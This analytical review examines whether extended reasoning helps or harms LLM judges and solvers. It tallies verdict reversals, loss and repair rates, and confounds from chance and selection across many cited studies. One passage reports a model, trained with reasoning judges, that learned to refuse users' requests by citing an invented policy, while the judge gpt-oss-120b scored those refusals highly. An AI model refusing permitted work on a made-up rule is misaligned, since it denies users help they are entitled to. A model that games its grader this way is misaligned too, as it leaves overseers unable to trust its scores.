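Some of the evidence that reasoning harms judges involves few changed verdicts. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o and three smaller judges with and without a brief written explanation. The judge rated responses from 1 to 9, and the response with the higher rating won. The researchers averaged all nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of using the single rating the judge would print. By this measure, judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B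 rated one response at a time on RewardBench, its accuracy was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without.

Suppose a judge rates two responses without writing an explanation, and its probability-weighted average ratings are 7.3 and 7.1. It would print a 7 for both, but the averages still show a slight preference for the first response. If the judge writes an explanation before rating, it may put nearly all of the probability on 7 for both responses, which would remove the preference. Its accuracy would then fall even though the ratings it prints haven't changed.

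The results suggest this was the main effect. Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities were always more concentrated after an explanation. When judges rated responses one at a time on RewardBench, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the averaged ratings, but only 1.4 points with the most probable rating. The most probable ratings also produced many ties. Without an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B gave both responses the same rating in 35% of RewardBench pairs, and each tie counted as half right.

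When the judges picked the better response directly, the explanation usually helped. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with an explanation and 33.4% without. GPT-4o was an exception on RewardBench, scoring 88.6% with an explanation and 90.5% without. All four judges are old models that wrote only short explanations, so these results are a weak guide to current judges that write thousands of tokens.

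### Counts from individual verdicts

The first of the two counts comes from *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs of olympiad problems with access to a reference solution. It gave each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass. It used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and about 10,400 at the high setting.

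Gemini's decisions matched those of the human graders on 168 of the 200 proofs (84.0%) at both settings, yet ten individual decisions changed. Since there are only two possible decisions and the total stayed the same, Gemini must have lost 5 of its 168 correct verdicts (3.0%) and repaired 5 of its 32 wrong ones (15.6%). The repair rate was 5.25 times the loss rate, which is exactly the break-even ratio for a judge that starts at 84% agreement. The extra reasoning raised the cost from $7.07 to $28.61.

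The paper's accuracy and F1 scores together imply that Gemini passed 83 proofs at the default setting and 77 at the high one. The F1 score measures how well the judge identified the proofs that deserved to pass. Eight of the ten changed verdicts must therefore have gone from pass to fail, and at least three of the five correct verdicts that Gemini abandoned were on proofs that the human graders had passed. With more reasoning, Gemini became slightly stricter, which removed some undeserved passes and some deserved ones.

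Five lost verdicts are too few to estimate the loss rate precisely. If we treat the proofs as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.3% to 6.8% for the loss rate and about 7% to 32% for the repair rate. The uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest, because the 200 proofs cover only 30 problems. Grayzel also ran Gemini only once at each setting, so some of the ten changes may have been due to chance.

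By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, agreed with the human graders on 72% of another sample of 200 proofs at minimal effort and 84% at the highest setting. It must have corrected at least 24 wrong verdicts, but it may also have abandoned up to 32 of its 144 correct ones. The 72% was a low starting point, because a judge that marked every proof in this sample as failing would have scored 68.5%.

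Grayzel concludes that the effect of reasoning effort depends on the model, but it could depend just as much on how much the model reasons at the lower setting. Gemini was already writing 2,400 tokens per proof at that setting, whereas GPT-OSS-120B started from minimal effort. Both results would also be consistent with some initial reasoning helping any judge and further reasoning adding little.

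The second count comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). A rubric is a list of criteria, and the judges decided how well a text met each one. The texts included chemistry answers, learners' essays, dialogues and chatbots' replies to health questions. The nine sets contained 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, all with human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at their default effort and again at high effort.

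High effort made little difference to accuracy. Across three judges and nine sets, accuracy rose in 12 cases and fell in 15. With the nine sets combined, Gemini gained 0.5 points, DeepSeek lost 0.4 and Luna stayed level. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only one of the 27 changes was statistically significant, a 2.5-point gain for Gemini on the essays. At high effort, Gemini used three times as many reasoning tokens and Luna 1.8 times as many.

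Rao and Callison-Burch report individual verdict changes for only part of one set, HealthBench, which contains the health replies. There they tested a system in which a cheap classifier, Jev, judged every pair and passed low-confidence ones to Gemini. Jev kept about 270 of the 406 pairs. On these, 11 of Gemini's own verdicts changed at high effort, 7 from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

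The 7 lost verdicts give a loss rate between 2.6% and 3.7%, close to the 3.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on proofs. The rate is a range because the paper doesn't report how many of the 270 verdicts were right to begin with. Gemini was right on 323 of all 406 pairs at default effort, so even if it was right on all 136 pairs that Jev passed on, it was right on at least 187 of the 270 that Jev kept. It was right on at most 266 of them, because it later repaired 4.

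The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but both come from Gemini models that were already reasoning at the lower setting. The HealthBench estimate also leaves out the pairs that Jev found difficult, where a judge might change its verdict more often. We can't infer much from either estimate about how many correct verdicts a judge abandons when it goes from no reasoning to a lot.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares frontier models' verdicts on moral questions with and without thinking, using the majority verdict of three runs in each mode. It reports that the share of scenarios in which thinking changed the verdict ranged from 1% for Claude and Gemini to 9% for Qwen3.5-397B, with GPT-5.5 at 6% and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 8%. The models were judging situations, not other models' outputs, and the figures don't separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

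Rao and Callison-Burch also found large differences between models. To measure how many verdicts change when the effort setting stays the same, they repeated the default run on 529 pairs eight days later.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed at high effort | Verdicts that changed in a repeat at default effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.1% | 19.6% |

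Many of these criteria have more than two levels, so the percentages can't be divided into harmful and corrective reversals. For Luna, high effort changed no more verdicts than rerunning the judge did. For Gemini, it changed twice as many as rerunning did, which suggests that about half of the changes at high effort would have happened without extra reasoning.

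## Why do other studies find that longer reasoning makes judges more accurate?

Most studies that found an improvement used tests on which judges initially make many errors, so reasoning can correct far more verdicts than it spoils. In the clearest case, Qwen3 judges became about ten percentage points more accurate, even though at least one of them lost 2% to 7% of its correct verdicts, depending on the type of question. In some studies, "longer reasoning" also includes extra votes or separately trained judges. Results for maths probably differ between studies because some judges were given the answer and others had to work it out.

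### Ten-point gains that include lost verdicts

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, with thinking off and on. They kept the prompt's content the same and showed each pair of responses in both orders. Averaged over RewardBench's four categories, thinking raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points at every model size.

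They also counted how often only one of the two modes was right. If we treat the verdicts without thinking as the early ones, these counts give all four outcomes:

| Category | Early accuracy | Harmful reversals | Corrective reversals | Final accuracy | Loss rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 96.1% | 1.9% | 56% |
| Chat Hard | 60.2% | 4.0% | 22.5% | 78.8% | 6.6% | 57% |
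| Safety | 84.2% | 2.7% | 6.2% | 87.7% | 3.2% | 39% |
| Reasoning | 81.6% | 1.7% | 16.6% | 96.4% | 2.1% | 90% |

This is a third item-by-item count, alongside the two from Gemini judges, and the only one in which the judge went from no reasoning to full reasoning. Its loss rates are similar to Gemini's 3%.

Chat Hard, which contains pairs with subtle differences, has both the highest loss rate and the largest gain. The judge lost about one in fifteen of its correct verdicts there, but its accuracy rose by 18.6 points because 40% of its early verdicts were wrong and it repaired more than half of them. By the break-even condition, a judge with the same loss and repair rates would become less accurate if its initial accuracy were above about 90%. In Chat, the judge repaired almost the same share of its errors but gained less than a point because it had few errors to repair.

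Jayarao and colleagues don't say which judge these counts describe. The totals closely match the 4-billion-parameter model in three categories, but in Reasoning the early accuracy is 81.6% in these counts and 77.1% in that model's main results. The two modes were separate runs with some randomness, so chance probably explains some of the reversals in both directions.

### Judges trained to reason

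*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for choosing the better response and −1 otherwise. The researchers then tested the judges on RewardBench with different token limits on their reasoning. If a judge was still reasoning at the limit, they cut the reasoning off and allowed 100 more tokens for the verdict. Accuracy rose with the limit at all three sizes.

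The curve doesn't show how many correct verdicts the judges abandoned as they reasoned. It may also exaggerate the value of reasoning, because training rewarded these judges for the verdict at the end of a full trace, which may make them unusually bad at judging from an unfinished one.

The researchers provided a fairer baseline by training other judges on the same data to answer without reasoning.

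| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 86.0% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| 7B, reasoning | 87.7% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 82.2% |
| 32B, direct | 96.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 32B, reasoning | 94.7% | 81.1% | 90.7% | 98.3% | 91.2% |

Against this baseline, reasoning adds only 2.0 points overall for the smaller judge and 0.8 for the larger one. Most of the benefit is in the Reasoning category, which consists of maths and coding problems. In Chat Hard, the larger reasoning judge was 4 points less accurate than the direct one, whereas thinking helped the Qwen3 judge most there. Starting accuracy may explain part of the difference. The Qwen3 judge started at 60%, so it would break even with a repair rate 1.5 times its loss rate. At the direct judge's 85%, the repair rate would have to be 5.7 times the loss rate.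 However, the direct and reasoning judges are separately trained models, so their disagreements aren't reversals by a single judge.

The same limitation applies to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had gpt-oss-120b score responses from 0 to 9 and treated its scores as correct. They trained three Qwen3-8B judges to imitate traces that gpt-oss-120b had written at low, medium and high effort, then trained the judges further with reinforcement learning. The table shows how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

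| Effort of the traces used in training | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Judges that reasoned more had better agreement, but reasoning length wasn't the only difference between them. The low-effort judge learned from about 125,000 examples and the high-effort judge from 164,000. The high-effort judge also benefited from imitating the kind of reasoning that produced the correct scores. When Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B judge by reinforcement learning alone, without any traces to imitate, it reached only 86.0. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, reached 87.8 after training without any reasoning.

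Agreement with gpt-oss-120b is also an imperfect measure of correctness. Liu and colleagues used their reasoning judges to train other models, one of which learned to refuse users' requests by citing an invented policy. gpt-oss-120b gave these refusals high scores.

Judges that start out accurate can still improve with reasoning, as their pairwise judges did. Without special training, Qwen3-8B chose the same response as gpt-oss-120b in 79.8% of pairs without reasoning and 85.0% with it. The trained versions did so in 90.0% and 94.8% of pairs. If we treat the two trained judges as one judge with and without reasoning, reasoning must have corrected at least 48% of the errors made without it.

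### More checks instead of a longer trace

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that judges improve "monotonically" with the number of reasoning tokens, meaning more tokens never make them worse. But Kim and colleagues added tokens mainly by having the judge write more traces, not by making one trace longer.

Kim and colleagues used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 maths solutions in which the judge has to find the first wrong step, if there is one. The judges had no reference answers. In the simplest condition, a judge checked the whole solution in one trace. They compared this with a majority vote over eight traces, a separate trace for each step (about 7.6 per solution), and both methods together. They reported F1 scores, which fall when a judge misses errors or raises false alarms.

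| Judge | One trace | Eight votes | One trace per step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

These averages rise steadily, but on GSM8K, the easiest of the four problem sets, the larger DeepSeek judge's score fell from 83.9 with one trace to 80.3 with a trace per step.

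False alarms may be the reason. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject about 15% of correct eight-step solutions. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues found that checking step by step made judges accept fewer wrong solutions but also reject more correct ones.

That experiment is also an exception to the rule that more tokens are better. The judges had to pick the best of eight answers to maths, science and coding problems. The larger DeepSeek judge picked a correct answer 51.1% of the time when it wrote one trace per answer, and 50.3% when it wrote one per step, or about ten per answer. Combining the two kinds of score gave 52.0%.

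### Gains on one question and losses on another

A judge can improve on average and still get worse at one part of its task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models as judges of AI agents that operate a computer. Each of the 305 tasks has about nine subgoals, which the agent has to complete in order. For every step the agent took, the judge decided which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A subgoal is infeasible if, for example, it requires a menu option that doesn't exist.

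The researchers compared the judges' verdicts at six effort levels with human labels. The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three judges. Each is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" verdicts, so a judge can't score well just by giving the more common verdict.

| Effort | Subgoal completed? | Subgoal feasible? | Average of all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.5 | 74.8 |
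| Low | 86.8 | 65.9 | 78.4 |
| Medium | 91.3 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| High | 93.3 | 65.8 | 81.5 |
| Extra high | 93.8 | 65.3 | 82.0 |
| Maximum | 94.3 | 61.9 | 82.0 |

Reasoning made Sol much better at recognizing completed subgoals but worse at recognizing infeasible ones. Human labelers marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases. Sol was already too optimistic without reasoning, giving that verdict in 9.7% of cases, and at maximum effort it did so in only 5.1%.

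Sol probably abandoned some correct verdicts of "infeasible", but we can't determine how many from these scores. Wang and colleagues scored feasibility only on steps where the judge had identified the right subgoal, so the set of scored steps changes with the effort level. The medium-sized judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, also got worse at judging feasibility, falling from 65.2 without reasoning to 62.0 at maximum effort. The smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 58.9 at both settings.

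The measured benefit of reasoning also depends on which settings a study compares. Terra's average score was 77.2 without reasoning, 75.6 at low effort, 77.1 at high effort and 80.9 at maximum effort. A study comparing no reasoning with high effort would have found no benefit, while one comparing low with maximum effort would have found a gain of 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a little reasoning may be worse than none because the model stops before it has thought the problem through.

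Some of the favorable evidence concerns consistency, not accuracy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test in which judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions and see every pair in both orders. The model gpt-oss-120b gave contradictory verdicts less often at higher reasoning effort, though the researchers call the benefit of deeper reasoning minor. Jayarao and colleagues found a clearer effect in their 4-billion-parameter judge. When they swapped the order of the responses, it kept its preference 83.4% of the time without thinking and 91.3% with thinking.

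These results don't directly measure accuracy, since a judge that always prefers the worse response is perfectly consistent. But more consistent judges are usually more accurate. Across thirteen judges, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between inconsistency on SAGE and error rate on RewardBench 2. Reasoning may therefore improve accuracy partly by making judges less likely to favor a response because of its position.

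### Why the maths results differ

Laddha and colleagues found that most of their small judges became less accurate in maths when they reasoned, but Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found that reasoning helped most in maths and coding. Both studies included Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

The judges' tasks were very different, though. Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, along with a full worked solution for the maths problems, while the judges in the other study often had to solve the problem themselves. Reasoning helps a judge solve a problem, but a judge that only needs to check whether two answers match gains little from it and has more chances to make a mistake.

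Results from Jayarao and colleagues fit this explanation. Without thinking, their 4-billion-parameter judge scored 77.1% in the Reasoning category. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised this to 85.7%, and thinking without a reference raised it to 96.1%. The reference therefore improved the score almost half as much as thinking did, even though it came from a model that could be wrong. Jayarao and colleagues don't report a score for thinking with a reference, which would show how much thinking adds once the judge has an answer to compare with.

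Having the answer also raises early accuracy, which leaves fewer errors to repair, but this can't be the whole explanation. A judge that started at 95% with the loss and repair rates from the Reasoning row in the first table would lose 2.0 points and repair 4.5, a net gain of 2.5. In Laddha and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B started above 94% in maths, and its accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Its repair rate must have been lower relative to its loss rate than in the Reasoning row, so the matching task seems to have changed the rates.

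Two features of the study could have contributed to this. First, the scoring was based only on the student's final answer. A judge that reasons at length may notice a faulty step, or a method that differs from the worked solution, and reject a correct answer.

Second, most of the students' answers were correct, at least on the easier problems. The two student models scored 95.5% and 82.5% on GSM8K, so about 89% of the answers there were right. If reasoning makes a judge stricter, as it did when Gemini graded olympiad proofs, the judge has many more correct answers to reject than wrong ones to catch. Strictness doesn't matter in pairwise judging, because the judge has to choose one of the responses.

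Neither study tested this explanation directly. A researcher could test it by giving the same judges the same maths solutions, with and without the correct answer, at short and long reasoning budgets. If the explanation is right, longer reasoning should help much more when the judge doesn't have the answer.

### Other differences between the studies

Judge size alone doesn't seem to explain much. Jayarao and colleagues found similar average gains at all three sizes. On OSWorld-Pro, the largest judge gained 7.2 points between no reasoning and maximum effort, the medium-sized judge gained 3.7, and the smallest gained 4.7.

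Training may matter more. Reinforcement learning penalizes every trace that ends in a wrong verdict, including those in which the judge reached the right verdict earlier. This should discourage harmful reversals, although none of these studies measured whether it does. Laddha and colleagues, by contrast, used general-purpose models with no special training as judges.

A prompt with clearer criteria can sometimes improve a judge's accuracy more than reasoning does. For RewardBench's Safety category, Jayarao and colleagues gave their judges a rubric that explained, for example, what a good refusal looks like. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 95.3% with the rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric.

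It also matters whether the judge decides how long to reason. In the same study, thinking multiplied computation by about 2.5 in Reasoning but only 1.5 in Chat, so the judge reasoned more where it had more to gain. A token limit, such as the one in *Reward Reasoning Model*, can shorten a trace but can't make a judge continue after it has finished. Kim and colleagues required extra work on every solution, and the larger DeepSeek judge got worse on the easiest problems when it had to check each step. None of these studies made a judge extend a finished trace, so they don't show whether accuracy would keep rising beyond that point.

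## How many reversals come from chance or from the choice of cases?

Chance can explain a large share of reversals, and for some judges nearly all of them. Judges often change their verdicts when run again at the same setting. A study that looks only at verdicts that started out right will also find losses, even if the extra reasoning has no effect. Some harm remains after allowing for both effects, but it seems small. In the most careful experiment, a model solving maths problems lost 3.6% of its correct answers after further reasoning, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

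### Repeating a judgment at the same setting

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, may explain some of the variation that Rao and Callison-Burch found between repeat runs. GPT-5.6 Luna, which changed about a sixth of its verdicts, accepts only a temperature of 1.0. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed an even larger share at a temperature of zero, so that setting doesn't guarantee the same verdict on every run.

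Overall rates like these hide large differences between items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. A question's flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. One judge was perfectly consistent on 8 questions and the other on 10, while each had a flip rate above 20% on 8 others. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

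Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality, so flip rates on ordinary items may be lower. The order of the responses also varied between runs, so some flips may come from the judges' preference for one position. The judges were more consistent at temperature zero, but not perfectly so.

A flip rate understates how often two runs disagree, because either run may be the unusual one. If a judge gives the more common of two verdicts 86% of the time, its flip rate is 14%, but two runs disagree 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Yagubyan's average flip rate implies that two runs would disagree on between 14% and 24% of the questions. A study that took one early and one final verdict from these judges could find that verdicts changed that often even if reasoning had no effect.

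### How many reversals chance predicts

Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of being right on every item, and we run it twice independently. It will be right and then wrong on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of items, and wrong and then right on another 9%. Its accuracy is 90% both times, but its loss rate is 10% and its repair rate is 90%. Someone who saw only the repair rate might think the second run had fixed nearly all of the judge's errors.

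Real judges are more predictable than this, because they nearly always get some items right and others wrong. If the judge has a chance *p* of being right on an item, two runs produce a harmful reversal with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and a corrective one with the same probability. Chance therefore produces equal numbers of both on average, but how many depends on the mix of items. All three judges below are 90% accurate:

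| Items | Harmful reversals | Corrective reversals | Loss rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of being right on every item | 9% | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% always right, 20% coin flips | 5% | 5% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 88% always right, 8% always wrong, 4% coin flips | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 10% |

The 3% loss rates in the two Gemini counts are well within this range. Gemini 3.1 Pro had five losses and five repairs on proofs, the even split that chance predicts. But on pairs with subtle differences, the Qwen3 judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested made 4.0% harmful and 22.5% corrective reversals, which is far too uneven for chance to be the main cause.

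Noise that affects only the final verdict lowers accuracy. Suppose a program misreads some of a judge's longer responses and so flips 5% of the final verdicts at random. If 900 of the judge's 1,000 early verdicts were correct, the noise makes 45 of those wrong and corrects 5 of the other 100, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. In general, flipping a share *e* of the verdicts changes accuracy by *e*(1 − 2*a*), where *a* is the accuracy of the early verdicts. The same noise would lower a 60%-accurate judge's accuracy by only 1 point.

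A judge can therefore lose several points without any mistake in its reasoning. If the flips are independent from run to run, a majority vote over three long runs would reduce the loss from 4 points to about 0.6. A loss that persists after voting is more likely to come from how the judge reasons about particular items.

### Selecting verdicts that started out right

A researcher studying lost verdicts might keep only the items that the judge got right the first time. With 1,000 items and a 90% chance of being right on each, that leaves about 900. On a second run, the judge gets about 90 of these wrong, so accuracy on the selected items falls from 100% to about 90% even though the judge hasn't changed. This happens because some of the first verdicts were right by chance, and the selected items include no wrong verdicts that a second run could correct.

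The loss rate is useful, but it counts only verdicts that started out right, so it has to be compared with how often those verdicts change when the short run is repeated. If both rates are 10%, the loss rate is no evidence that longer reasoning does harm.

Picking the best point along each trace exaggerates losses even more. Guan and colleagues cut traces from six solvers at many points and generated 16 answers at each cut. For each trace, they compared accuracy at the end with accuracy at the best cut, the one with the highest share of correct answers. On average, accuracy was 9.03 points lower at the end, and 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the best cut.

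Luck alone can make a trace appear to lose accuracy. If the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 cuts, and each cut is scored on 16 answers, the highest-scoring cut will score about 73% on average. The trace will appear to lose about 23 points, even though the model's chance of being right never changed.

Guan and colleagues' own check suggests that this affected their result. The average drop was 11.07 points when they used only 4 of the 16 answers at each cut, 9.87 with 8 answers and 9.34 with 12. These figures lie on a straight line when plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers, and a rough extrapolation gives a drop of about 7 points with unlimited answers. Even that figure would rely on hindsight, since nobody knows in advance which cut will be best.

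The drop also varied between tests, from 1.83 points on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, to 16.98 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each. More of the correct early answers are probably lucky guesses on GPQA-Diamond than on MATH-500, and lucky guesses are also a problem with judges' early verdicts.

### The value of stopping

Whether a model should stop reasoning depends on two probabilities at the same point in a trace. Let *c* be the chance that the model would be right if forced to answer now, and *f* the chance that its finished answer will be right. Zhou and colleagues call *c* the "commitment" and *f* the "verdict", though *f* is a probability, not a judge's decision. The value of stopping is *c* − *f*. If *c* is 92% and *f* is 88%, stopping at such points would gain 4 correct answers per 100 traces.

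Tracking *f* over time can't show that reasoning is doing harm. If *f* is an accurate forecast of the final answer, it already accounts for the effect of the remaining reasoning. If we could predict that *f* was about to fall, it would already be too high. So *f* has no predictable trend, even in a model that regularly abandons correct answers.

The current answer's chance of being right can have a trend. At the end of the trace, the current answer is the finished answer, so *c* and *f* become equal. Today's *f* must therefore equal today's *c* plus every change in *c* that we expect before the end:

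*f* = *c* + expected remaining change in *c*

*c* − *f* = −(expected remaining change in *c*)

An early-stopping rule can therefore improve accuracy only by stopping where further reasoning would be expected to make the answer worse. Stopping elsewhere can still be worthwhile to save tokens.

### Continuing from 379 correct answers

Zhou and colleagues measured this gap in solvers. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, solve MATH-500 problems in up to 4,096 tokens each. They cut every trace that had a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens at the first point where this occurred, whether or not the trace ended correctly. This gave them 379 prefixes, and the model continued each one four times.

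Of these continuations, 96.4% ended with the correct answer, an average loss of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). For 348 of the 379 prefixes, all four continuations kept the correct answer. Another 18 prefixes lost it in one continuation, and 13 lost it in at least two. Those 13 account for about two-thirds of all the losses.

The 3.6 points are a loss rate, not the overall effect of reasoning, because every prefix began with a correct answer and continuing could not improve on it. Another experiment also captured repairs. The same model wrote eight new traces for each of 367 problems. Of the 2,936 traces, 100 had a correct early answer and ended wrong, while 249 had no correct early answer but ended right. Repairs outnumbered losses by 2.5 to 1, even though counting traces that had a correct answer at any early cut inflates the losses.

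The 100 losses were concentrated in certain problems to a degree that chance alone would almost never produce. If every problem had carried the same risk, the losses would have affected about 89 problems, but they affected only 57. Ten problems accounted for 40% of the losses, and in five problems the model lost the correct answer in at least five of its eight traces.

Twelve of the 379 prefixes came from traces that had originally ended in a wrong answer. New continuations from these twelve kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the other prefixes. The rates should have been similar if the original losses had been pure luck. In an earlier test with eight continuations per prefix, every continuation kept the correct answer for two of the twelve, every continuation lost it for another two, and results were mixed for the other eight. Reversals therefore seem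 to depend on both chance and the particular problem or prefix.

Some of these losses may have occurred because the model ran out of tokens, not because its reasoning led to a different verdict. In the earlier test, the researchers had to force the final answer in 85 of the 96 continuations from these twelve prefixes, compared with 28 of 96 from matched prefixes whose traces had ended correctly. But a higher token limit didn't remove the losses. When new traces could run to 16,384 tokens, 3.3% lost a correct early answer, compared with 2.5% when the researchers cut the same traces at 4,096.

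### Planted errors and perfect stopping

Zhou and colleagues planted the wrong answers mentioned earlier at 90 of the 379 prefixes, each in a sentence where the model seems to notice an error. In most cases, the model had given the planted answer to the same problem in another run. When forced to answer right after the sentence, the model was correct only 32.2% of the time and gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time.

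When the model continued reasoning after the planted sentence, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, almost the same as the 94.4% from the same prefixes without the sentence. Only 5.0% of its final answers matched the planted one. Stopping the model right after the planted sentence therefore lowered accuracy by about 61 points compared with letting it continue. A vaguer sentence, with a mention of a mistake but no new answer, had little effect even on the forced answers, 91.7% of which were correct.

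A forced answer can thus turn wrong for a while before the model returns to the correct one. Counting every temporary change in a judge's forced verdicts would therefore overstate the number of lasting reversals.

To measure how much a perfect stopping rule could gain, the researchers then simulated an oracle, which uses the correct answer to stop each trace at the first cut where the model's answer is right. On traces set aside for testing, this raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. It also saved 39% of the tokens. The test sets contained only 110 and 80 traces, so each gain amounts to two more correct answers.

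None of the practical stopping rules, which don't know the right answer, improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. The oracle's gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points are also close to the 1.83-point average drop that Guan and colleagues reported on MATH-500. At least on this kind of problem, there seems to be little accuracy to recover by stopping early.

### Falling accuracy among improving answers

Studies often plot a model's accuracy at each token count using only the traces still running. This curve can fall even when the answers are getting better, because traces on easy problems finish early and drop out.

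Suppose 100 traces are running at 2,048 tokens, and 60 of them have a correct current answer. By 2,560 tokens, 40 traces have finished, 36 of them correctly. The remaining 60 traces had only 24 correct answers (40%) at 2,048 tokens. As they continue, 9 wrong answers become right and 3 right ones become wrong, leaving 30 correct (50%). The curve falls from 60% to 50% because removing the finished traces lowers it by 20 points (60% to 40%), while changed answers raise it by 10 (40% to 50%).

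Zhou and colleagues applied this split to six solvers, adding up the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Some of their results, in percentage points:

| Model and test | Change in the curve | From changed answers | From changed membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
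| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MATH-500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

The traces that were still running improved on average in every configuration tested, so any drop in the curve came from finished traces leaving the count. A study of judges should therefore keep finished traces in the count at every later cut.

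The same problem arises when a study groups finished traces by length. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale and then decide whether a document supports a claim, which is close to what a judge does. They divided about 29,300 test examples into ten equal groups by rationale length. Accuracy was highest for rationales of medium length and lower for very short and very long ones.

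Each claim appears at only one length, so the curve compares different claims, not the same claim after different amounts of reasoning. It therefore doesn't show that the model should stop before its rationales get too long. Harder claims may lead to longer rationales. Rao and colleagues also say that length isn't the cause, because longer rationales tend to go with harder examples and more evidence to combine.

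The model accepted too many claims when its rationales were short, often because the claims repeated words from the document, and rejected too many when its rationales were very long. Long reasoning may make the model overcautious, or claims that require a lot of evidence may be both slow to check and easy to reject wrongly. To tell which, the researchers would have to cut the long rationales short and see whether the verdicts improved.

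Trace length can be misleading, as Zhou and colleagues' maths results show. Each additional 512 tokens in the finished traces was associated with a drop in accuracy of 9.1 points for the smaller model and 8.6 points for the larger one. Excluding traces that had hit the token limit reduced these drops to 2.4 and 1.1 points.

### Lost successes at higher effort

Reversals also appear when users raise a model's effort setting, and here too chance may explain many of them. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models as solvers and agents. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, every model failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight tasks that it had solved at high effort and solved five that it had failed.

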